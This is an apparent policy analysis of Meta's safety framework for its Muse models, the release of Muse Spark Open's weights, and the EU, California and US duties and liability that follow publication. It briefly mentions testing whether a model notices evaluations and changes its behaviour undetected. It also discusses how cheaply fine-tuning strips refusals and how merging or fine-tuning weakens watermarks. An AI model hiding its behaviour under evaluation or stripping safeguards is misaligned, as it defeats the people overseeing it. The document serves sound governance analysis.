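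For loss of control, Meta first checks, among other things, whether the model can reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person two hours or more. If it can, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether the model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour without being caught.

The framework uses two inconsistent baselines for these risks. Meta includes a catastrophic outcome only if people could not already bring it about without general-purpose AI, so other companies' models do not make a new release look safer. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". A new model might therefore show little uplift because the comparison group already had a similar one. The framework does not explain how Meta would decide if the two baselines gave different answers.

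### Who approves a release

After adding safeguards, Meta assesses the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the release. Another part of the framework requires approval for deployment from the Chief AI Officer, who also supervises the director.

Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also promotes Meta's models in public. Constantin reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, Wang called it the company's biggest jump in performance yet. Meta has some checks on his power over releases. A separate internal team reviews its risk management, the board oversees compliance, and staff can report breaches of the framework confidentially. But nobody outside the company can block a release, and the framework does not give the director a veto over Wang.

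### What changes when Meta plans to publish the weights

When Meta tests safeguards on a hosted model, it assumes an attacker who can send requests and try to trick the model. If it plans to release the weights, it also considers an attacker who can train the model further.

Meta also promises to search harder for dangerous abilities when it is considering publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. In those cases, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most the model could do. This means training the model to be good at the dangerous subject and then testing it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta commits firmly to this training, but says only that the tests "may include" other kinds of fine-tuning, such as removing refusals.

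A model's risk level can therefore depend on how Meta plans to release it. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, and 80 per cent after fine-tuning. Meta could rate a hosted release moderate risk at once, but it would have to treat an open release as high risk until it had run the harder tests.

Meta's approach is weakest where the fine-tuned model turns out to be dangerous. Meta says it will not release a model with high chemical or biological risk unless it has strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. But it sets passing scores only for refusals, not for how the model should behave after someone has trained it to comply. The small models tested in TamperBench all failed when altered. A larger one might do better, but Meta would need unusually good evidence to rely on refusals in a model that anyone can fine-tune.

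The last step is a preparedness report, which Meta promises for every frontier release, open or closed. It should include the risk assessment for each area, the test methods and results, any known problems with the tests, the safeguards, and the reasons for release. It should also include evidence from any earlier, more limited use of the model. Meta may remove trade secrets, but says it will explain why as far as it safely can.

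Meta also promises to update a report promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, such as a move "from a closed deployment to an open release". This commitment is clearer than the EU's Code, which leaves a gap for models that a company hosts first and publishes later. But the timing is weaker, because the original report is due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and updating it "promptly" could mean doing so after the weights are public.

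### Muse Wonder stays closed and Muse Spark opens

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that a release that month accompanied an essay by Zuckerberg in favour of openness. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), an automated news summary, Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. If Glimmer uses all its weights for each token, it would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold. The computation used to train Muse Spark would not count towards it.

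Meta found the decision harder for its larger models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September without saying whether it would publish the weights. Constantin reported that Meta had not decided, but still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Wang described 1.3 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model.

On 12 October Meta launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), customers can use Wonder through Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code, while Wonder Full is for Muse Code subscribers. Meta trained both from larger base models than Muse Spark's, and reported that they did better on kinds of task that their later training had not targeted. This helps customers, but it also makes the models' dangerous abilities harder to predict from tests on a few familiar subjects.

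Meta is keeping Wonder closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Wang gave reasons related to security and performance. "Performance" seems to refer to the model's capability, since AiSeek summarises Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most capable models. AiSeek also reports that, about five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without releasing them. The two positions are compatible if "releasing" includes selling access to a hosted model, but hard to reconcile if it means publishing the weights.

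Holding back the best model for a few months has some of the safety value of a staged release. But the policy is based on how Meta's models compare with one another, while a model's danger depends on what it can do. The first Muse Spark probably reached the high level in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, and the arrival of Wonder did not change that.

Three days after the Wonder launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion weights, with 42 billion active at each step, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta says it is built for coding and for long tasks with little supervision. People could download it on the first day from Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop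 computers, with 512 GB of memory each.

The PyTorch project, whose tools many developers use to train models, published support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open the day the model was released. This helps companies adapt the model to their own work, but it also makes good training software available to attackers. A realistic test therefore has to assume that an attacker has such software, as OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

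Computation is no great obstacle either. Training Muse Spark Open on 300 million tokens, as many as *Deep Ignorance* used in its attacks, would take about 6 × (42 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6), or 7.6 × 10^19 FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed would do that in about 42 hours. In practice an attacker would need many chips just to hold the model, and would use them less efficiently, but a small company could afford it.

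### Comparing the release with the promises

Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It published the detailed results in a model card on Hugging Face but deferred the full evaluation report.

Meta used a framework under a different name from April's, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Its announcement links to a separate page about the framework but does not list the thresholds or explain how they differ from those in version 2. The newer framework may have changed some of the earlier commitments, so comparing the release with version 2 shows how it fits with what Meta promised in April, but not necessarily whether Meta broke a rule that still applied in October.

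| Promise in version 2 | What Meta said in the October announcement |
|---|---|
| Test the model before safeguards and give it a risk level | It evaluated the model under the newer framework; it did not state the level before safeguards |
| Train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do | Nothing about such training |
| Check that safeguards hold against attackers who can train the model further | It had added safety training and found "strong safeguards"; nothing about fine-tuning attacks |
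| Update the preparedness report when a closed model becomes open | Detailed results in the model card, with a full report to follow |
| Involve outside experts where appropriate | No outside tester named |

An announcement is a short document written for customers, so Meta may have run tests that it doesn't mention there. But open and hosted releases differ most on these points, and Meta would be expected to explain them in the full report.

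The main question is how Muse Spark 1.2's risk fell to an acceptable level. Meta had already judged that the first Muse Spark was probably high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and a later version is unlikely to be much less capable in those subjects.

Meta may have found that it had been too cautious. "Likely" high and "could not rule out" high express uncertainty, and better tests might have shown that the model could not help much with a real weapon. That would be the most reassuring explanation, because it would still hold after someone removed the safeguards.

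Alternatively, Meta may have relied on the additional safety training. Published research gives little reason to expect such training to survive a determined attempt at removal, so Meta would need to show how hard its testers tried to remove it. Or the newer framework may judge open models differently, for example by how much they add to the open-weight models people can already download. That might be defensible, but it would be a change from defining catastrophic outcomes against a world without general-purpose AI.

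Readers cannot tell from the announcement which explanation is right. The explanations have very different implications for the next release, and the preparedness report is meant to settle such questions.

Meta has published more detail before. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, has separate sections on laboratory troubleshooting, hacking challenges, social engineering, refusals, governance and security. Meta also had Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, test the first Muse Spark. Both releases were closed, so Meta could have tightened the safeguards if a reader of the reports had found a mistake.

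The delay matters more for Muse Spark Open because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if an outside biologist finds a serious error in the full report. Others soon had copies of the weights. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* page, for example, offers a repackaged version with instructions for running it on a user's own computer.

The announcement also gives no sign that a government tested the model before release. The US Commerce Department signed testing agreements with three companies in May, but Meta was not one of them, and the White House's voluntary review reportedly excludes open-weight models. Meta may have arranged private tests with a government body or an outside laboratory, but disclosing them would have been an easy way to make its safety claims more convincing.

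Meta did take one useful precaution, intentionally or not, by hosting Muse Spark 1.2 before publishing the weights. This amounted to a staged release. Under version 2, the preparedness report should include what Meta learned from that period. Evidence that many people had tried and failed to misuse the hosted model would be reassuring about its ordinary behaviour, but would be of little use in predicting how a fine-tuned version would behave.

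### Which duties come from the law?

In the EU, Meta's legal position depends first on how much computation it used to train the model, which it did not state in the announcement. A model of this size passes the systemic-risk threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens. Meta trained the earlier Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the newer model could be above or below the threshold. Later training also counts toward the threshold, and a model built for long coding tasks may well have needed a lot of it.

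The EU's full testing duties apply if the total is above the threshold and Meta has not successfully argued that the model lacks systemic risk. Most of these duties began when Meta offered the hosted version in the EU, if that was the model's first release there. The European Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk even if the total is below the threshold.

Meta probably has to provide the basic documentation the EU requires in any case. It published the weights under its own licence with "limited commercial terms", which allow "many developers" to use the model for free. If other developers need separate permission, the licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

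Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show that its own methods are an adequate alternative. Version 2 of its framework would leave some gaps. The Code requires companies to assess the risk of large populations being manipulated, but Meta's framework does not list this among its catastrophic risks. Meta also treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research, arguing that attackers find materials harder to get than information. That argument has some force, but the Commission could still ask Meta to test whether its models help people build these weapons.

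Meta's revenue is far above the $500 million limit in California's law, and Muse Wonder may well be above the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Meta trained Wonder at a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power, and a hundred thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would pass that threshold in a little over three weeks. If Wonder is above it, Meta must publish and follow a safety framework for models of that size, and may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

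Muse Spark Open is much less likely to qualify. To reach 10^26 operations, Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens in the main run or use an enormous amount of compute in later training. California may therefore require a transparency report for the closed model but not for the open one. The law might still prohibit Meta from falsely claiming that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds, because that claim concerns Meta's compliance with its own framework. However, the attorney general would have to argue that the ban on false statements extends to a model below the compute limit.

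No federal law required Meta to test the model, the White House accord it joined in September is voluntary, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

EU law may therefore require Meta to test a model like Muse Spark Open, including with deliberate attacks, and to show officials the results. No law clearly required it to publish a full evaluation report before the weights. Meta's own framework is the source of the promise to train the model in dangerous subjects, the cut-offs for hacking and the commitment to update the report when a closed model becomes open. Meta can revise that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and by October it was already using one with a different name.

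## What does the original developer still owe after publication?

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has legal duties, but few of them give it any power over downloaded copies. Under EU law, the provider of a model with systemic risk must look out for harm, report serious incidents and keep its risk assessment up to date. California also requires incident reports, and New York will from January 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to recall a model, although nobody can collect the copies already downloaded. Injured people may be able to sue, but no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is liable for harm done with weights it published.

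### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, made this question prominent in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), barred developers from training such a model until they were able to carry out a "full shutdown".

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. A developer controls every copy of a hosted model, but only the copies of an open-weight model that run on its own servers. Shutting down an open-weight model would therefore have ended the developer's hosted service while every downloaded copy kept working.

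Other duties would have continued after release. Each year the developer would have had to re-examine its safeguards, hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but incidents involving a derivative only if it controlled that derivative. It would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it.

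The bill's most demanding rule applied at release. A developer could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill also voided any licence clause that passed this liability to whoever downloaded the weights.

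SB 1047 would have held a developer responsible later for a judgement it made before publishing, but would not have required the developer to control copies it had given away.

### Which derivatives stayed the developer's responsibility

SB 1047 counted both unmodified copies of a covered model and copies combined with other software as derivatives. Someone who fine-tuned a copy using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so became the developer of a new model, with all the duties that involved. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to stay responsible.

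Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million. A company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning at those prices would have passed the cost limit but not the computing limit, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. If computing prices fell by two-thirds, fine-tuning would reach both limits at about the same point.

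SB 1047 defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy altered with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $200, and so left out the cheapest and most likely way to strip a model's safeguards. The drafters surely did not intend this. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from an organisation that co-sponsored the bill, described $10 million as the level below which the person doing the fine-tuning had no obligations. The bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. But a developer facing a large penalty would certainly have pointed to the literal wording.

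### Objections, amendments and the veto

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* criticized an earlier version of the bill, which it understood to require a shutdown of the model and all its derivatives. The alliance, which promotes open AI development, correctly objected that a developer has no control over a model once a third party has downloaded it. Wiener accepted the objection and, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, said the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify the text.

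The objections about derivatives were harder to meet. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that the maker of a word processor cannot give an assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, made a similar complaint, saying the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

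An open-weight model is like a word processor in that its developer cannot supervise the people who use it. But the two differ in how much they can add to a user's abilities. A criminal can write a ransom note by hand, but someone without training in virology cannot easily replace a model that supplies that expertise.

Understanding AI argued that Meta could not stop people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals, so its only way to comply with SB 1047 might be not to publish a large model at all. It was also unclear whether a company could defend itself by showing that its model did more to prevent cyberattacks than to help them, and cautious lawyers would advise against relying on that defense. The article quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, as replying that if it stopped a release, the release should have been stopped. The two sides therefore largely agreed that the bill might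 stop releases, but disagreed about whether large models were dangerous enough to justify it.

Wiener moved the line between the original developer and the modifier more than once. An earlier version of the bill put it at a quarter of the original training compute (2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26), according to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The August amendments added the $10 million limit and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

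Another amendment dealt with causation. Calvin explained that the original developer would be responsible for harm only if its model had materially enabled the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This resembles the test of marginal risk, but applied to a single event after it has happened.

Mozilla (2024) still opposed the bill after the legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He did not mention open weights or derivatives. The veto therefore did not settle the argument about derivatives, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains neither a shutdown duty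 nor any rule that makes a developer responsible for versions of its model made by others.

### Monitoring a model that the provider cannot see

EU law goes further than California's. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk after release, whether or not it has published the weights. Providers of less capable models have much less to do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those without the open-source exemption must keep their technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

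The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to gather information about what the model can do, how it behaves and what effects it has. It suggests eleven methods, several of which work without access to users' requests. A developer can pay people who report flaws, run a reporting channel, support outside research, and search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people are using the model.

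If the developer also sells a hosted version, it must monitor that too. Monitoring provides data on real use, but probably not on people planning attacks, since they can download the weights and avoid the hosted version's logging and account checks.

The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process. Publishing the weights gives evaluators access to the published version, but they must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful. The developer would have to provide that version through a private service or on its own premises, because publishing it would give it to everybody. A signatory cannot sue evaluators who follow its reasonable rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings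 by more than 30 business days.

This may be the most useful monitoring duty for open weights. Many outside researchers can examine a published model in ways its developer did not think of, and they do not need to know who else is using it.

### Keeping the risk assessment current

A signatory must update its model report when it has reason to believe that its case for release no longer holds. Some of the Code's examples are events outside the company, such as a serious incident involving a similar model, or a new test method that makes the original results look wrong. Suppose a developer published a model's weights after a worst-case fine-tuning test found little danger, and six months later a university team used a better method and got much higher scores from the same weights. The developer would have to revise its report even though the model had not changed.

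The Code asks for an updated report within "a reasonable amount of time", and the company must give it to the AI Office within five business days of its approval, with the same extension available as for the original report. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this regular update if the model's abilities and possible uses have not changed. That exception could be misleading for an open-weight model, because the developer's own file stays the same while other people add tools and training to their copies. The six-monthly duty may also lapse when the company releases a more capable model, even though the older weights are still as dangerous as before.

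If the updated assessment shows that the risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it, and then assess the risk again. A developer that hosts its own model can do all of this, but the developer of an open-weight model can act only on future downloads, so the risk may be just as unacceptable at the end of the procedure. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to belong in their framework's red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, including hosting platforms and the people defending likely targets.

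### When must a developer report an incident?

Reporting rules are easier to apply to open weights because a company can report what it knows without controlling the model. Their deadlines differ considerably.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
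| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

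In the EU, reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but urgent ones go to an authority that can act on the danger, such as the police.

All of these deadlines start when the company learns of a problem. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of how others use it, so it will usually hear about an attack from a victim, a security firm or a newspaper, and may never learn that its model was involved. An attacker has no reason to say which model he used, and may not have told anyone that he used one.

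The EU Code partly deals with this by requiring signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell downstream modifiers, users and others how to report an incident. A company must report an incident when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, without waiting for proof. It must eventually include the inputs that led to the harmful output. The developer of a downloaded model will rarely have these, but the Code allows it to record that they are missing.

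It is less clear whether an incident involving someone else's derivative counts as involving the original developer's model. The Code covers indirect involvement and provides for reports from modifiers, which suggests that such an incident counts, at least where the original weights contributed to the harm. A developer that reads the rule more narrowly would learn much less from incidents involving derivatives, which are the cases that matter most.

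SB 53 fits open weights less well. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that leads to death or injury. When a licence allows everyone to download and alter the weights, almost none of this is unauthorised. Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law sets a high threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If someone used a fine-tuned open model in an attack that killed ten people, the developer might have no duty to report it to California, but would have ten days to report the deaths under the EU Code. SB 53 does require a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it identifies incidents, but the developer decides how thoroughly to look for them.

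### Can the Commission recall published weights?

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

*Article 93* gives the European Commission its strongest power. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. That condition does not apply to a recall, although a provider would surely argue in court that a recall without comparable evidence was not necessary. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a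 model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Under Article 101 the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaks its other duties under the Act intentionally or negligently, or refuses to give the Commission information or access.

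The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, the products built on models. Recalling a system means trying to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawing it means trying to stop further supply. If the Commission applies these definitions to models by analogy, a developer could comply by making a serious effort even if many copies survive, because both definitions are based on a measure's aim.

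Meta could withdraw a model like Muse Spark Open fairly easily by deleting the official files and asking Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop offering them. A recall would also involve asking known users to stop using the model, asking platforms to remove repackaged copies and derivatives, and publishing a clear warning. Meta would have some influence over the companies it works with but little over a stranger who keeps the files on a private server. Under a permissive licence, the developer may not even have the right to revoke permission.

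Such a recall would still have an effect, because large companies would mostly comply and new products would use other models. But it would work best on the people least likely to cause harm. If the model was also good at finding software flaws, security teams might give it up while attackers kept it. The Commission would have to consider that before requesting a recall, and in some cases a warning with a replacement model might do more good.

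### Liability in the EU

A regulator can fine a developer, but fines do not compensate victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes compensation easier to obtain in some cases. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some circumstances, which helps claimants when only the developer has the test results.

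A model that Meta published in October 2026 is probably covered by the older rules, at least until Meta releases a new version. For later models, a developer might rely on the directive's exclusion for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research could well qualify, but a company that publishes one to attract customers, or uses a licence with commercial restrictions, would have a much weaker case. Weights published without source code may also not count as open source under the directive. If a business builds excluded software into a product and the software is defective, the victim can sue that business but not the original developer.

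Liability is hardest to assign when someone modifies the model after release. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it to others, takes on the maker's liability for it. The original maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. If an attacker removes a model's refusals, the developer would argue that the model was safe when released, and the claimant would argue that it was already defective because the developer knew that anyone could remove the refusals in a few hours. The test under the directive is what safety the public is entitled to expect, taking account of foreseeable use, and a court could reasonably accept either argument.

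The directive also gives developers a reason to keep issuing corrected versions. A maker cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose later if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within its control. But under the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the maker should not be liable when the owner failed to install an update the maker had supplied. Publishing a patch therefore helps the developer legally even if few people use it.

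The directive would not cover many of the harms that worry regulators. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A company whose network was destroyed by an AI-assisted attack would have to rely on national law.

### Liability in the United States

American claims would mostly rest on state law. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A developer that published a highly capable model without testing a fine-tuned version would have a weak defense, since researchers have shown for years that fine-tuning easily removes refusals. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss could be used as evidence of what a careful developer does.

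The developer would reply that a criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable and was the danger that care should have prevented. The developer could also argue that the attacker would have done the same thing with another model. This defence becomes stronger as more open-weight models reach the same level, so each release may make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the next.

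A court hearing a product-liability claim would first have to decide whether a set of weights is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his death. But that case concerned an app that the company ran and could change at any time.

Older cases about machines are a closer match for altered weights. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was injured by a plastic-moulding machine after a customer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the design, because it did not have to build safety features that nobody could bypass. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn people about using the grinder without its guard, even though the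 customer had removed the guard.

Courts that followed these cases would probably reject a design claim based only on the removal of a model's refusals, but expect the developer to warn users about how fine-tuning can affect safeguards. That duty would help a hospital whose fine-tuning had accidentally weakened its model's safeguards, but not the victim of an attacker who removed them on purpose. A claimant could try to distinguish *Robinson* by arguing that a safeguard anyone can remove for tens of dollars was never a serious one.

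A developer may also have to warn users after release. The American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability, an influential summary of the law, says this depends partly on whether the seller can identify and reach them. It recognises no general duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily. Both rules favour developers of open-weight models, who usually do not know who has the weights.

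Courts have not yet tested these arguments on published weights. Tse and colleagues also treat responsibility for harmful modification as an open question. Insurers and company lawyers therefore have to guess at developers' liability, and the first judgment could change release decisions faster than a new statute would.

### What the developer can still find out

All these duties depend on what the developer can learn about a model running elsewhere. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on this subject, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Tse and colleagues cite it on how developers lose visibility into a model after it is downloaded. They say that methods for monitoring open-weight models are underdeveloped and note that developers acknowledge this, giving Meta's 2026 framework as an example.

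The simplest remaining method is to watch public derivatives. Anyone can search for altered versions on platforms such as Hugging Face, and researchers have begun to trace which models descend from which. A developer could download the most popular derivatives each month and run its dangerous-capability tests on them. If one scored much higher than the developer's own worst-case version, the original estimate was too low, and the developer could warn others and update its report. This would miss derivatives that people keep private, but it seems fairly cheap for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

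Tse and colleagues report that people who upload a derivative do not reliably keep the original model's use restrictions, so a user may never see the rules or warnings that the developer published.

### Can watermarks and fingerprints show where a model went?

A fingerprint is a sign in a model's weights or behaviour that identifies the model it came from. It could show that a supposedly new product is built on someone else's weights, as Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model writes that lets a detector recognise the text later.

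Hosts usually add a watermark as the model generates text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that this does not work for published weights, because whoever runs the model can skip that step. The developer has to build the watermark into the weights instead.

One method they tested, GaussMark, adds a small amount of secret random noise, ε, to some of the weights. To check a text, the detector works out g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely. It then measures how closely this direction matches the secret noise:

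Z = (ε · g) / (σ × ‖g‖)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise and ‖g‖ is the length of g. Z varies around zero for text unrelated to the watermarked model and tends to be higher for text from the model. If the developer counts scores above about 2.33 as matches, it will wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unrelated texts. That may be acceptable for checking one document, but searching a million would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

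Ordinary changes to a model can weaken its watermark. If someone averages the watermarked weights, θ + ε, with the original weights, θ, the result is θ + ε/2, which halves the watermark's noise, ε. Gloaguen and colleagues tested watermarks against such merging, compression, the removal of some weights and fine-tuning. Most watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived them all. Merging with the unmarked original is a harsh test, because a developer would normally keep that version private. But *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) warns that even merging done for other reasons can remove a watermark, and presents the first watermark designed to withstand merging.

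Fine-tuning can still weaken watermarks. *OpenStamp* (2026) introduced a watermark that lasted better than three earlier ones when researchers trained Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on up to 60 million tokens of web text, but all four became weaker. By the 6 × P × D formula, that much training takes about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on one Nvidia H100 chip at half its peak speed. Training a model to follow instructions can also leave the watermark strong in general text but weak in the answers people ask for.

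Everyone who downloads a model normally gets the same weights with the same watermark, so even a perfect watermark would show only which model produced a text, not who was running it. That could help a developer meet its reporting duties or help a victim show which company's model was involved. Watermarks are of little use when the harm comes from a few short computer commands, because such commands contain too little text for the detector.

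### Warnings and patches

Warnings and corrected versions are the most practical tools left, because the developer can issue them without knowing what each user is doing. Their main limit is that they depend on users' cooperation. A bank that learns its model can leak customer records has a strong reason to install a new version, but someone who chose the model for its weak safeguards will want to keep the old one.

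A developer can prepare for problems with a model before they arise. It could ask people for an email address when they download the weights and use it only for security notices, without losing the EU's open-source exemption. The list would miss anyone who got the model from a third party, but it would probably include many companies that build products on the model. The developer could also agree with the main hosts on how quickly they will replace a faulty version.

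A public warning can make matters worse if it explains how to exploit a flaw that most copies still have. Software companies often handle this by telling large users privately, giving them time to update and then publishing the details. The same approach would work for a model that gives bad medical advice or is easy to trick into revealing private data. But if the danger is an ability in the weights, such as skill at breaking into networks, no update removes it from the old copies. The developer's most useful warning is then to the likely targets, who can repair their own systems even if people keep using the model.

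## What burden falls on those who modify, host or use the weights?

Most people who modify, host or use an open-weight model have few legal duties beyond those in ordinary law. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training, which is far more than it takes to remove the safeguards. The duties of companies that build products on the weights depend on what the product does, and the most demanding duties do not start until December 2027. The model's licence may add restrictions, but people often drop these when they pass the model on.

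### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission set this test because the AI Act does not explain when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. Since a significant difference is hard to judge, the Commission suggests a simpler indication, whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

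The rule applies only to people other than the model's developer. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a developer's changes to its own model never create a new one. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, it can be unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The Commission looks partly at who controls the weights, and someone who has downloaded them plainly does.

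Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company that modifies it becomes the provider if the modification uses about a third of that, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on one billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books, takes far less. The usual formula multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9, or about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This is about 0.006 per cent of the original training compute. To become the provider, the company would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens.

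Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. Meta, for example, did not state the figure when it announced Muse Spark Open. If a modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

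| Original model | Limit for the modifier | Tokens needed to reach it |
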